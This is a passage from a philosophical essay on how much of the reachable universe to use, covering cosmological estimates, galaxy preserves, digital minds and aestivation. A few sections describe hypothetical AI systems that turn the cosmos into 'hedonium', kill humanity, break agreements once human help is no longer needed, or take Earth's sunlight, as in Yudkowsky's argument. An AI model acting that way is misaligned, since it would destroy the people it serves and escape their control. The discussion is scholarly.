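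In that case speed matters again, because people die during any delay. If 1 per cent of them die each year, a one-year delay has to raise the chance of survival by about one percentage point to be worthwhile. On the total view, with a billion usable years ahead, an increase of one part in a billion would be enough. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

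The view also weakens the case for distant galaxies. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, six billion people could have more than three each. Unless a second galaxy would make someone noticeably better off, most of the affectable universe has little value for them.

### How large the reachable region is

Bostrom chose the supercluster because it was big enough to make his point, but on a linear view nearly all the achievable value lies outside it. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so the supercluster has at most a hundred-millionth of them.

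Ord measures distances as they are today, ignoring the future expansion of space. On this measure, light that set out at the Big Bang can never travel more than 62.9 billion light years, because the gaps between galaxies grow ever faster. It has already travelled 46.4 billion, the radius of the observable universe. Light that leaves Earth now can travel the remaining 16.5 billion. From an estimate of the density of galaxies, Ord calculates that a sphere of that radius contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty.

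That is less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can currently observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), pictures like the Hubble Deep Field consist largely of galaxies that are already beyond the boundary. The boundary exists only because the expansion of space is accelerating. If the acceleration stopped for good, there would be no such fixed limit. Ord regards the nature of the dark energy that drives the acceleration as one of the largest uncertainties in cosmology.

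Spacecraft would not reach as far as light does. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) designed a programme around self-copying 30-gram machines. Robots would take Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the sun, which would power launches towards other galaxies. On arrival, each machine would slow down with a rocket, copy itself from local material and send the copies on to nearby stars. The table converts the paper's distances to light years.

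| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket for slowing down | Greatest distance (light years) | Bright galaxies in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nuclear fission | 4.0 billion | 116 million |
| 80% | nuclear fusion | 7.6 billion | 762 million |
| 99% | antimatter | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion |

Ord's figures are higher. A craft that maintains half the speed of light gets half as far as light, so it can reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes reach about a twentieth of that number, for two reasons. The probes coast, so the expansion of space slows them and they get only about half as far as Ord's craft, which stop along the way to regain speed. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies, which are fewer than half of those in Ord's estimate.

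Every year about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach. This is only one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume, so Ord sees little reason to rush. A year's delay is worth it if it improves the speed of the craft, the chance of success or the quality of what civilisation does in each galaxy by that proportion. Waiting a million years loses about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, a hundred million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, will be reachable.

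Ord's figures also suggest that unused starlight may be a minor part of the waste. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could harness this process would lose little by arriving after some of the stars had burnt out, and it might have reasons to postpone using the energy. The engineering is speculative, but if it works, most of the loss from delay would come from galaxies moving out of reach.

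### What a reason to stop would have to be worth

Bostrom's paper is about whether and when to settle space, but its assumptions also bear on how much of it to use. If lives don't count for less because many others exist, the last galaxy within reach is worth as much as the first. On this linear view, a civilisation that stops at ten billion galaxies, half of those within reach, gives up half the achievable value, so it needs a reason to stop that outweighs ten billion more flourishing galaxies. On a saturating view, it may have had nearly all the value long before, and so can stop without special justification.

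The energy needed to get there is unlikely to be such a reason. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that their solar collectors could supply enough energy to launch probes at every galaxy in reach in at most six hours. With 500-ton machines instead of 30-gram ones, it could take about 11,400 years, still very little compared with billions of years of use. They identify intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of the design. If there were ten times as much of the larger dust, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group.

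Even if value is linear, risk can be a sufficient reason not to expand further. Suppose a civilisation has N equally good galaxies and can try to add one more, but with a probability q of losing everything. The attempt raises expected value only if (1 − q) × (N + 1) is greater than N, so q must be below 1/(N + 1). A civilisation with one galaxy could accept a risk of almost a half, but one with ten billion galaxies should refuse any risk above one in ten billion. The threshold is lower for the larger civilisation because it has more to lose, while the next galaxy is worth the same to both.

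Linear value is therefore compatible with proportionate use, which means taking resources only as far as their added value outweighs the risks, the claims of others and the options lost. But if an expedition endangers only itself, uses almost no resources and wrongs nobody, a linear view favours sending it however many galaxies the civilisation already has.

### Others who might use what we leave

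If we leave those galaxies alone, other civilisations may occupy some of them. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and colleagues, models "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Hanson and colleagues use them to explain why humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe. If such civilisations eventually fill most of space, life that sees an empty sky, as we do, has to appear before they arrive.

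If others exist, taking a galaxy adds only the difference in value between what we would do with it and what would otherwise happen there. Suppose others would settle a share s of the galaxies we could take, and would create q times as much value in each as we would. Taking all of them then adds 1 − s × q of the value we would create there. If others would settle 80 per cent and use them half as well, we add 60 per cent. If they would settle all of them and use them equally well, we add nothing, because under an impartial theory it does not matter whose descendants flourish. If they would fill the galaxies with suffering, q is negative, and we add more than the value we would create there.

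Bostrom also noted in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled parts of it by the time we could arrive. The expected gain per galaxy may therefore fall with distance even on a linear view, where extra value never counts for less, because others may already have settled the more distant galaxies.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how the same possibility could start a race. Each civilisation might be content to leave the universe alone, but fear that another will seize resources and use them for bad ends. Since the launches take few resources, each has a reason to get there first, if only to station unobtrusive "police probes" that prevent others from misusing the galaxies. On an impartial view, racing makes sense only if we expect the others to do worse than we would, because otherwise it changes who controls the galaxies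 without making the universe better.

An empty-looking sky may also be poor evidence that no one else is out there. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the assumption by Hanson and colleagues that expanding civilisations are easy to see. Ord explains that a civilisation could settle a galaxy but postpone any visible activity until the light could no longer reach anyone outside its final territory, in which case we would discover it only when it arrived.

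### Whether the future would be good

The argument for safety assumes that the future is worth saving. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because people commonly think that even present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not choose to provide them. If the average life were bad, a linear view would count every additional settled galaxy as a further loss.

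*Beyond Existential Risk* considers the opposite of common-sense utopia, a future in which all the solar system's resources sustain enormous numbers of beings in excruciating pain. MacAskill finds it intuitive that ten times as many such beings could be ten times as bad, even though a utopia ten times as large does not seem ten times as good. If goodness has a ceiling near one happy solar system but badness has no floor, the worst future in reach is about 10²² times as bad as the best is good. If we also give tiny probabilities full weight, even a one in 10²² chance of that future would make human survival bad in expectation. MacAskill uses this result against people who defend Maxipok by appealing to a ceiling on value, since their view might recommend extinction.

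If goodness and badness both grow linearly and at the same rate, such a tiny chance is not enough. The sign of the expected value then depends on whether future people are likely to use more resources well or badly. MacAskill expects some powerful people to try to maximise the good and far fewer to try to maximise the bad. He also suggests that the apparent imbalance between human pain and pleasure may be an accident of evolution. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can hardly gain as much that quickly, so natural selection favoured intense pain more than intense joy. Other kinds of minds might be capable of joys as strong as our worst pains. This is a reason for hope, but the beings who fill the galaxies may not have such minds.

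A small positive expected value would also change the priorities. Suppose surviving futures are on average a tenth as good as the best achievable one, and the risk of extinction is 10 per cent. Eliminating that risk would add about as much expected value as raising the average surviving future from 10 to about 11 per cent of the best. If the expected value were negative, preventing extinction alone would make things worse, but improving the future could still be worthwhile.

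A defender of survival can add that people who survive could still decide not to settle space if it looks likely to go badly, whereas extinction leaves nobody to change course. That reply is strongest if careful people remain in control, because the rulers most likely to fill galaxies with suffering are also the least likely to hold back to prevent it.

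## Keeping a small region for existing life: proposals from 2014 to 2022

On a linear view, a civilisation has reason to put every galaxy within reach to its best use, including our own. If the matter in people, animals and forests could produce far more value in some other arrangement, the same reasoning favours taking the Earth apart. Several writers have proposed a compromise in which existing life keeps a small region and the rest of the cosmos goes to whatever use creates the most value. The proposed regions range from Earth and its surroundings to the whole Milky Way.

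### The Milky Way as a preserve

Bostrom proposed keeping a small region for existing life in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing an AI that works out what is morally right and then does it. If the correct moral theory is hedonistic utilitarianism, an act is permissible only if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might therefore convert the whole accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so the conversion would probably kill everyone.

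Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years, and devote the other galaxies, a hundred billion by his count, to pleasure. This would achieve a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)" at a much smaller sacrifice. He accepts that keeping the galaxy would be wrong on the theory in question, because converting it would produce more pleasure. Someone who prefers the compromise therefore doesn't put morality above everything else, but he thinks she can still give it great weight.

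In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Haggstrom (2014) disputes this last claim. All the other galaxies become hedonium in either case, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. In his example, 10²⁴ beings would thrive in the preserve, whereas 10⁴⁵ even happier beings could exist if the AI converted the galaxy. By utilitarian standards, choosing the preserve would be far worse than anything anyone has done on Earth. He suggests that pointing to the other galaxies may be no better than excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Yet Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and says he doesn't know what he would do if the choice were his.

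Whether the fraction matters depends on how value grows. Linear views are separable, so on those views Haggstrom is right that the other galaxies are irrelevant. If value saturates, the fraction is a good guide, but then there was little reason to convert the other galaxies.

The fraction can also be misleading if the best achievable total is close to zero. Haggstrom mentions the possibility that every sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure. A hedonistic utilitarian AI would then aim for a universe without sentient beings, and a preserve would contain all the suffering that remained. However small the preserve was, it would account for the whole difference in value between a universe that included it and the best one.

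### What the preserve costs

Even on a linear view, a small preserve matters if keeping it makes the rest of the plan more likely to succeed. People who expect to lose their homes and lives have strong reason to resist, but they may cooperate if they can keep their galaxy.

Suppose there are N equally valuable galaxies, and a utilitarian has a chance p of securing all of them if she offers no preserve. If she gives up one galaxy, her chance of securing the others rises to p + Δ. Assume that the preserve itself is worth nothing by her standards. Offering it raises expected value if

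(p + Δ) × (N − 1) > p × N,

which simplifies to Δ > p/(N − 1).

With 20 billion galaxies and p close to 1, Δ must exceed about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 20 billion. If p is a half, an improvement half that size is enough. The table compares preserves of different sizes, using the earlier figure of 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach. The last column uses Bostrom's 2003 estimate that one star could power 10²⁵ simulated people at once.

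| What existing life keeps | Stars | Improvement needed if success is nearly certain | Simulated people forgone at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solar system | 1 | 5 × 10⁻²² | 10²⁵ |
| The Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10³⁶ |
| 0.01 per cent of everything | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁴² |

Haggstrom is right that a loss of 10³⁶ people at a time is enormous. But on the linear view that makes it enormous, the loss is worth accepting for a tiny gain in probability, because 20 billion galaxies are at stake. A gain of one in a million would be worth 20,000 galaxies.

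The result also holds under quite different astronomical estimates. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) put the number of reachable stars at only 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. The Milky Way would then be between a billionth and a ten-millionth of that total, and giving it up would still be worthwhile for an improvement of one in ten million.

However, the calculation doesn't justify a preserve in the case Haggstrom describes, where someone is writing the last lines of the AI's program and has complete control over what it will do. If her chance of success is already above 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹¹, no preserve can raise it enough to make up for losing a galaxy. A linear view therefore supports the compromise only until one side is certain to win.

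### Values that a small share can satisfy

This kind of compromise also requires existing people to be content with a small share. Bostrom's proposal depends on the difference between satiable and insatiable values. A person's wish to stay healthy, see her family flourish and know that forests and animals survive is satiable, but a hedonistic utilitarian's wish for as much pleasure as possible is insatiable because every further galaxy can provide more. Giving people with satiable values all they can use deprives the utilitarian of only a tiny fraction of what she wants, while giving her everything may leave them with nothing.

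Bostrom and colleagues develop the contrast into a principle for public policy. They consider a future in which AI far more capable than humans has greatly enlarged the economy. If the world economy doubled about six times, to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of its output would be enough to pay every human $40,000 a year.

In another of their examples, a planner cares mostly about people's wish for meat and only a little about animals. While the economy is small, she may permit factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. Once the economy is large enough, she discourages it because the higher price of meat then hardly matters. She would do so sooner if she cared more about animals, and never if she didn't care about them at all.

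They conclude that in a very rich future, ensuring that generosity isn't zero matters more than raising its average level. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity. It could arise because many groups have some influence and each looks after something different, or because a single very powerful actor cares slightly about many things.

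Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons to want such a future. Many people alive today would prefer it. Those in power might be wrong about what is valuable, and giving other moral views a small share would guard against that error while giving up little. Some may also recognise a duty to be charitable. A separate argument, which doesn't depend on how little is given up, is that developing superhuman AI puts everyone at risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it, so fairness entitles existing people to a share of the benefits as compensation for a danger they didn't choose.

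The principle applies to values that meet little objection apart from the resources they would use. A planet-sized wildlife reserve may not qualify, because someone who thinks hunger, disease and predators make most wild animals' lives bad will object to the reserve itself. The principle also can't satisfy someone who wants the entire cosmos to stay as it is, because a small share would not be enough.

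### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that minds running on computers could get vastly more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. They call a being with this ability a "super-beneficiary". The philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier used the term "utility monster" for an imaginary creature that gains more from every sacrifice than other people lose. He argued that utilitarianism seems to require all of us to sacrifice ourselves to it.

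Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways such minds could come about. Some concern resource use and speed. Digital minds can multiply as fast as someone can supply hardware, and they don't need human housing or transport. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Computer clocks also run millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year.

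Other ways depend on what wellbeing is. If it consists of pleasure, designers could leave out the boredom and habituation that reduce human enjoyment. If it consists of getting what one wants, they could create minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist, though some theories exclude wishes that odd. If it includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, machines might surpass us in all of them.

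The size of a mind may also affect how efficiently it turns resources into wellbeing. If wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind, enormous numbers of tiny minds would produce the most wellbeing, whereas if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Their case doesn't depend on any particular source of efficiency, because one is enough to create beings who benefit far more than humans do.

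They then compare three ways of dividing the resources:

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | Value on the total view | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | close to zero | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100% | close to zero |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | about 99.99% | perhaps over 90% |

If both sides fear getting nothing, they should find policy C attractive. Someone who holds the total view should prefer C to a gamble between A and B unless the chance of B is above 99.99 per cent, and someone who takes the human perspective should prefer C unless the chance of A is above 90 per cent. Both therefore do better with C when the chance of B is between 10 and 99.99 per cent. Work from 2025 and 2026, including a proposal called "Stratified Utopia", develops the idea of such bargains further.

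The 90 per cent figure in the last row needs support. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Shulman and Bostrom never explain why 0.01 per cent of the resources would be nearly as good for humans as all of them. They presumably assume that extra resources add little once everyone has a very high standard of living, but Bostrom suggested in 2003 that future technology might make this untrue.

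Whether the figure is right depends on how human wellbeing grows with resources. One possible curve is r/(r + k), where r is the number of stars humanity has and k is the number that would give it half of its maximum possible wellbeing. On this curve, 0.01 per cent of the 2 × 10²¹ stars is worth at least 90 per cent as much as all of them if k is below about 200,000 galaxies' worth of stars. If wellbeing grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, as in the earlier table, the same share is worth 81 per cent as much. If wellbeing is linear in resources, humans are insatiable claimants too, and 0.01 per cent of the resources is worth only 0.01 per cent as much as all of them.

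There is also a moral argument for policy C, which applies even to someone who thinks B is probably best. She might be wrong about population ethics, and a small share for humans would limit the damage if she is. Shulman and Bostrom find this plausible, but note that it depends on how one handles moral uncertainty. If she multiplies the stakes on each theory by the probability that the theory is true, the total view can outweigh the others even when she thinks it unlikely, because the last 0.01 per cent is worth so much more on that view. If each theory instead has influence in proportion to its probability, as in a parliament, the representatives of existing people can secure what they need while the others give up little.

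### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

Someone might favour such a division even if nobody had to bargain for it. Baum and Owe's *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), a preprint from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, starts from the question "What should be done with the cosmos?", which they call the Big Question. They imagine a genie that grants humans a single wish. It can do anything the laws of physics allow across the accessible cosmos, but it can't reason about morality, so humans must tell it what to aim for.

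This leads to their Difficult Question, which is whether humans should make way for something superior in every morally relevant respect if all humans would die as a result. Baum and Owe think it is wrong to favour a species merely for being that species, but they still find the question hard. Many people think we should create as much value as possible, and many also think that human extinction would be a terrible loss. A second version of the question concerns all life on Earth, because someone with no special concern for humans could still hesitate to replace everything alive.

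Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and some of its surroundings for existing life, and "radically optimiz[ing]" the rest of the accessible cosmos. They leave open where to draw the boundary, what to optimise for outside it, and what to do inside it. The Earth-Cosmos Binary is therefore a family of proposals that includes Bostrom's Milky Way preserve. They trace the idea to science fiction such as Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), in which biological and enhanced humans keep Earth while computerised minds run on hardware throughout the solar system.

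They first defend the division as a compromise between preserving and optimising. Apart from five interstellar probes and the light that reaches our telescopes, life on Earth has interacted with almost nothing outside the solar system. Keeping to a small region might restrict space missions and astronomy, but most of life could continue much as before. The optimisers would lose very little, since Earth is such a small part of the cosmos.

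A committed optimiser can reply that there is no reason to stop at the boundary. If turning a desert into a forest is better than preserving the desert, turning the Earth into something superior may also be better. Baum and Owe accept the logic of this reply and say they can't definitively reject it.

Others object that humans should leave the cosmos alone. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston sees value in the natural processes that shape planets, even where nothing lives. Proposals to keep parts of the solar system as wilderness reflect a similar concern. Baum and Owe doubt that this value is large enough to protect the whole cosmos. They find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into a dead planet would be an improvement, and infer that turning dead planets into Earths would be good. This inference supports bringing life to many dead planets, but someone who values natural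 processes could accept it and still want to leave a large share of dead planets untouched.

The paper's most ambitious argument is that the division could be the best possible outcome, not only a compromise. Nobody can both preserve a place and radically optimise it. If preserving Earth is more valuable than converting it, and the opposite is true everywhere else, then in the ideal cosmos Earth would be preserved and everything else converted.

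How plausible that is depends on the value of what could replace Earth. If the resources of the solar system could support 10²⁵ simulated people at once, someone who counts all their lives equally must believe that keeping Earth as it is would be worth more than all of them. That belief is much easier to hold if the value of extra lives levels off. The optimality argument also favours a small preserve. We know of no life, history or ecosystems beyond Earth, so including the other stars of the Milky Way would set aside a hundred billion times the resources without preserving any more of what makes Earth special. The compromise argument could justify a larger region, because the size then depends on what existing people would accept.

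Baum and Owe also expect the division to reduce conflict. People may disagree violently about whether to build technology that could replace them, and a war over it could destroy civilisation. The linear calculation favours the preserve most strongly here, because reducing the chance of such a war by just one in 20 billion would make up for the loss of a galaxy. They add that nobody should have to accept a decision they object to, but admit that most of those affected can't take part in it, since many of them would exist only as a result of it.

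Another argument for the preserve is that it provides insurance. An AI told to maximise happiness might misunderstand and fill the cosmos with smiley faces, which could be worth nothing. The preserve would still have value, provided the same failure didn't destroy its boundary. But this insurance has little appeal on a linear view. If converting a galaxy works with probability c, and a converted galaxy is worth m times as much as a preserved one, conversion has the higher expected value whenever c × m is greater than 1. In Haggstrom's example m is at least 10²¹, so even a one in a billion chance of success would favour conversion. The insurance is worth much more to people with satiable values, because a secure preserve gives them most of what they want.

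The cosmos could be divided into more than two regions. Baum and Owe sketch versions in which groups with different values optimise different parts of it. In "Indigenous Cosmic Cheese", the optimised region has holes for planets with life of their own. Baum and Owe also consider what happens if the optimisers discover better methods as they spread outwards. The Difficult Question would then arise for the region they have already transformed, and they could preserve it and use the new methods only beyond it. This might happen repeatedly.

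Such later preserves could require setting aside far more than the Milky Way. If the optimisers make their discovery after travelling half the greatest distance they can reach, preserving the whole region behind them would set aside an eighth of all reachable galaxies.

### Keeping the agreement

A division that everyone accepts beforehand can still fail if one side later becomes much stronger. Shulman and Bostrom consider preventing this harder than describing a good division. If digital minds could vote and multiply freely, they would soon be a huge majority and could change the laws that protect human property. A universal basic income would also run out quickly if every new copy had an equal claim to it.

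Humans who want to keep a special share therefore have to limit the claims of others who may need the resources more. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have long used similar privileges to excuse oppression. They suggest testing each rule by asking whether it would be acceptable among humans in the same position. If people could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict reproduction, so comparable limits on reproduction by digital minds need not be discriminatory. Societies also already pay to support minorities with expensive needs, among which Shulman and Bostrom include the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

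One practical solution is to design most digital minds to want to honour the agreement. This may look like manufacturing their consent, and many people would object to parents who engineered their children's loyalties. Shulman and Bostrom reply that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences, since there may be no natural default. They also think it might be possible to engineer these preferences without the inner conflicts this could cause in a human.

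Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objects in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the preserve's small size will not protect anyone if the stronger side has no wish to keep the agreement. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. If it pursued as much energy as possible and gained nothing from our survival, it would take that light too. Similarly, a man with $170 billion doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks, although that is the same fraction of his wealth.

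Epsilon-magnanimity is one reply, because the fewer resources the preserve takes, the less the AI has to care about us to provide it. An AI with even a slight concern for existing life, and no contrary wish about what happens on Earth, might spare the planet. Baum and Owe mention the possibility that superior beings would enjoy having life on Earth around, much as people enjoy pets, historical specimens or wildlife reserves. An AI that needed human cooperation early on might also agree to spare Earth, but it would need a reason to keep its word once it no longer needed our help. None of these replies shows that an AI would have such a motive. Yudkowsky's objection refutes the claim that an AI would spare Earth just because doing so takes few resources, but it doesn't show that a weak motive is unlikely.

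### Growing populations and comfortable incumbents

A small region can satisfy everyone who exists today and still be too small for their descendants. At the density of common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion people around each star, the Milky Way has room for 10²² people. A population of eight billion growing by 1 per cent a year would reach that number in about 2,800 years, ignoring travel time between stars. A preserve meant to last for billions of years therefore needs some limit on population as well as a boundary.

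New people also create a problem for anyone who infers the value of the cosmos from individual needs. Suppose that beyond some point, further resources add almost nothing to a person's life. On the total view, spare resources should then go to additional people, each of whom would benefit from them as much as she did. Twice as many stars can support twice as many satisfied people, so the best achievable value still grows linearly with resources. Satiable needs mean that looking after existing people takes few resources, but they don't show that the remaining galaxies would have little value.

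But existing people may prefer to leave those galaxies empty. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them to residents who oppose new housing near their homes ("NIMBY" stands for "not in my back yard"). Existing people have political power, and the people who would benefit from a larger future can't lobby for it because they don't exist yet. The result could be a pleasant, peaceful civilisation that never achieves most of the value a total utilitarian hopes for. This outcome might meet much less resistance than a threat of extinction, since nobody would suffer a visible disaster.

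The essay gives private planets as an example of how interests could clash. If too many people want a planet to themselves, making room for more people means disappointing some existing people. But the essay also predicts that larger populations will bring better art, faster science and more kinds of community to choose from. Digital people who could edit their own desires might give up those that require a lot of resources, so crowding need not make them unhappy.

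In the comments, one reader doubts that a desire for comfort would lead people to keep the future population small. The Milky Way alone has enough stars to give everyone alive a solar system, and most other stars are too far away to be much use to any one person. People who want to feel richer than their neighbours will probably compete for scarce places on Earth, and that competition would use almost none of the resources that future minds could use. The commenter expects taste to matter more, because some people may find an untouched universe more beautiful than one packed with happy minds. Preserving one galaxy would do very little to satisfy them.

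## Waiting and wilderness: limits on use proposed from 2017 to 2019

Even if value has no ceiling and every additional good counts in full, as linear views hold, a civilisation can have reasons to leave resources unused. The same resources might produce more value later, or using them too fast might harm the people who come after.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, assume that nearly all goals, from happy minds to knowledge, benefit from more computation. They then ask when a civilisation should do its computing. The answer depends on Landauer's limit, the least energy it takes to erase one bit of information:

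E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero. A computer can in principle avoid most of this cost by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. But it still has to erase bits to correct errors and to prepare fresh memory, so a civilisation with finite energy can only do a finite amount of computing.

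The coldest surroundings available everywhere are the radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at about 3 kelvin. This radiation cools exponentially as space expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by radiation that the accelerating expansion itself produces. Each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Earth's mass, turned into energy at that temperature, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could now. They call waiting "aestivation", the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest that it could explain why we see no aliens.

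The floor also gives the civilisation a reason to stop waiting eventually. If the universe cooled for ever, waiting a little longer would always be better, and the civilisation would never use its energy. Starting before the temperature reaches the floor may also be reasonable, because below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin errors come mainly from quantum effects that further cooling doesn't prevent. The radiation will cool to that temperature in some 270 billion years, when a joule would allow about 300 million times as much computation as it does today.

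On a linear view, a civilisation that could otherwise use all its resources immediately should wait the 270 billion years for a gain of that size if its chance of surviving the wait is above one in 300 million. If the yearly risk of losing everything is constant, it must be below about 7 in 100 billion. At one in a billion, the chance of surviving would be only about 10⁻¹¹⁷, far too low to justify waiting. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilisations to have reduced such risks to a minimum, but that minimum would have to be extremely low.

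A civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should expand before it waits, because most galaxies will have moved out of reach long before the universe is cold enough. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that it would then leave machines on guard to stop latecomers, and impatient members of its own society, from using the resources early.

How far a civilisation should expand depends on what it values. The expansion of space will eventually cut distant regions off from one another. If value requires contact, as it might for a civilisation that prizes shared knowledge, there is little to gain beyond one supercluster. If happiness or beauty is good wherever it occurs, more distant regions are still worth having. In a footnote, Sandberg and colleagues also consider "stay at home" civilisations with bounded values, which could wait because local resources will eventually satisfy them.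 These civilisations run the risk that a more expansive one may arrive in the meantime.

### Why there may be nothing to gain by waiting

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that this reasoning gets the physics wrong. Erasing a bit moves entropy, a measure of disorder, out of the computer and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues assume it must go into the background radiation, where disposal does take less energy as the temperature falls. But anything below its maximum entropy can also absorb it, and today's universe is full of such things.

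Suppose a civilisation has a hot body and a cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine, and the engine can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cold body. This can continue until the two temperatures are equal. The greatest number of bits it can erase is

N = (S_max − S)/(k × ln 2),

where S is the combined entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max is their combined entropy once they have reached the same temperature. The temperature of the background radiation does not appear in the formula, so the civilisation can erase the same number of bits today as in a trillion years.

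Waiting helps only after a civilisation has used up all such differences within the matter it controls. Its only remaining source of power is then the difference between its matter and the cooling radiation outside. It gains almost nothing after the first round if it uses that difference continually as the radiation cools, but if it waits until the radiation is coldest, it can erase a number of bits roughly proportional to 1/T.

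Even at that stage, it can instead build a large container, trap some of the radiation inside and put the entropy there. Because it controls the trapped radiation, it can reverse the process later and loses nothing by acting early. It can repeat this as long as it can find matter for more containers. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter with no usable energy left.

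They warn that their model is simple and that a more realistic cosmology might remove the incentive to wait. They also note that all of this applies equally to goals other than computing, such as moving stars around as art.

The rebuttal seems right about present conditions, with stars still shining into cold space. It does not affect other reasons to wait. For instance, a civilisation that is unsure what is valuable may want to avoid using up what it cannot replace. But the two papers differ only on when to use resources, and on both accounts a civilisation that wants more computation has a reason to acquire them early.

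### One-eighth of the solar system

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019), an astrophysicist and a philosopher, propose that while economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use at most one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. This limit applies to all generations combined. It covers planets, moons, asteroids and comets, but not the Sun, and perhaps not Jupiter, whose gravity may make its material too hard to extract.

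They base the figure on how quickly exponential growth uses up a finite stock. At 3.5 per cent a year, roughly the growth in iron use since the Industrial Revolution, use doubles about every 20 years. They estimate that the asteroid belt contains about 10¹⁸ tonnes of iron. People mined about 2.2 billion tonnes of iron ore on Earth in 2016. If mining in the belt started at that rate and grew by 3.5 per cent a year, the total extracted after t years would be about

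63 billion × (1.035ᵗ − 1) tonnes.

Counting ore as if it were pure iron, this gives the following dates.

| Years after mining starts | Share of the belt's iron used |
|---|---|
| 420 | one-eighth |
| 440 | a quarter |
| 460 | half |
| 480 | all |

Elvis and Milligan estimate, in rounder numbers, that using the first eighth would take 400 years. That eighth contains more than a million times the Earth's known iron reserves, and use that doubles every 20 years grows a millionfold in twenty doublings. The rest would run out three doublings, or 60 years, later. In *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, Elvis told Scientific American that he had hoped the answer would be something like 10,000 years.

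More distant supplies would not postpone exhaustion by much. Elvis and Milligan estimate that the icy bodies beyond Neptune would add about 60 years, and the much more distant Oort cloud of comets another 80. The amounts of material are very uncertain, but at this growth rate even a hundredfold error would move the date by only about 130 years.

The 60 years are meant to give people time to change to an economy that needs no new raw materials. Elvis and Milligan think we should agree on the limit now, because it will be harder to introduce once powerful industries depend on further growth. They also argue that the limit would require little of anyone for a long time. Even excluding the four largest asteroids, an eighth of the belt's iron would be enough to build two million rings of girders around the Sun at the Earth's distance.

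Elvis and Milligan expect people with quite different ethical theories to accept the limit, because it depends only on a duty to consider future generations, and only over roughly the next 500 years. Theories based on rights, consequences or virtues all tend to recognise such a duty. People can accept the limit without believing that asteroids matter in themselves. Elvis and Milligan use "wilderness" to mean only places that people may visit and study but not use as a regular source of materials.

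### A permanent reserve or a warning line

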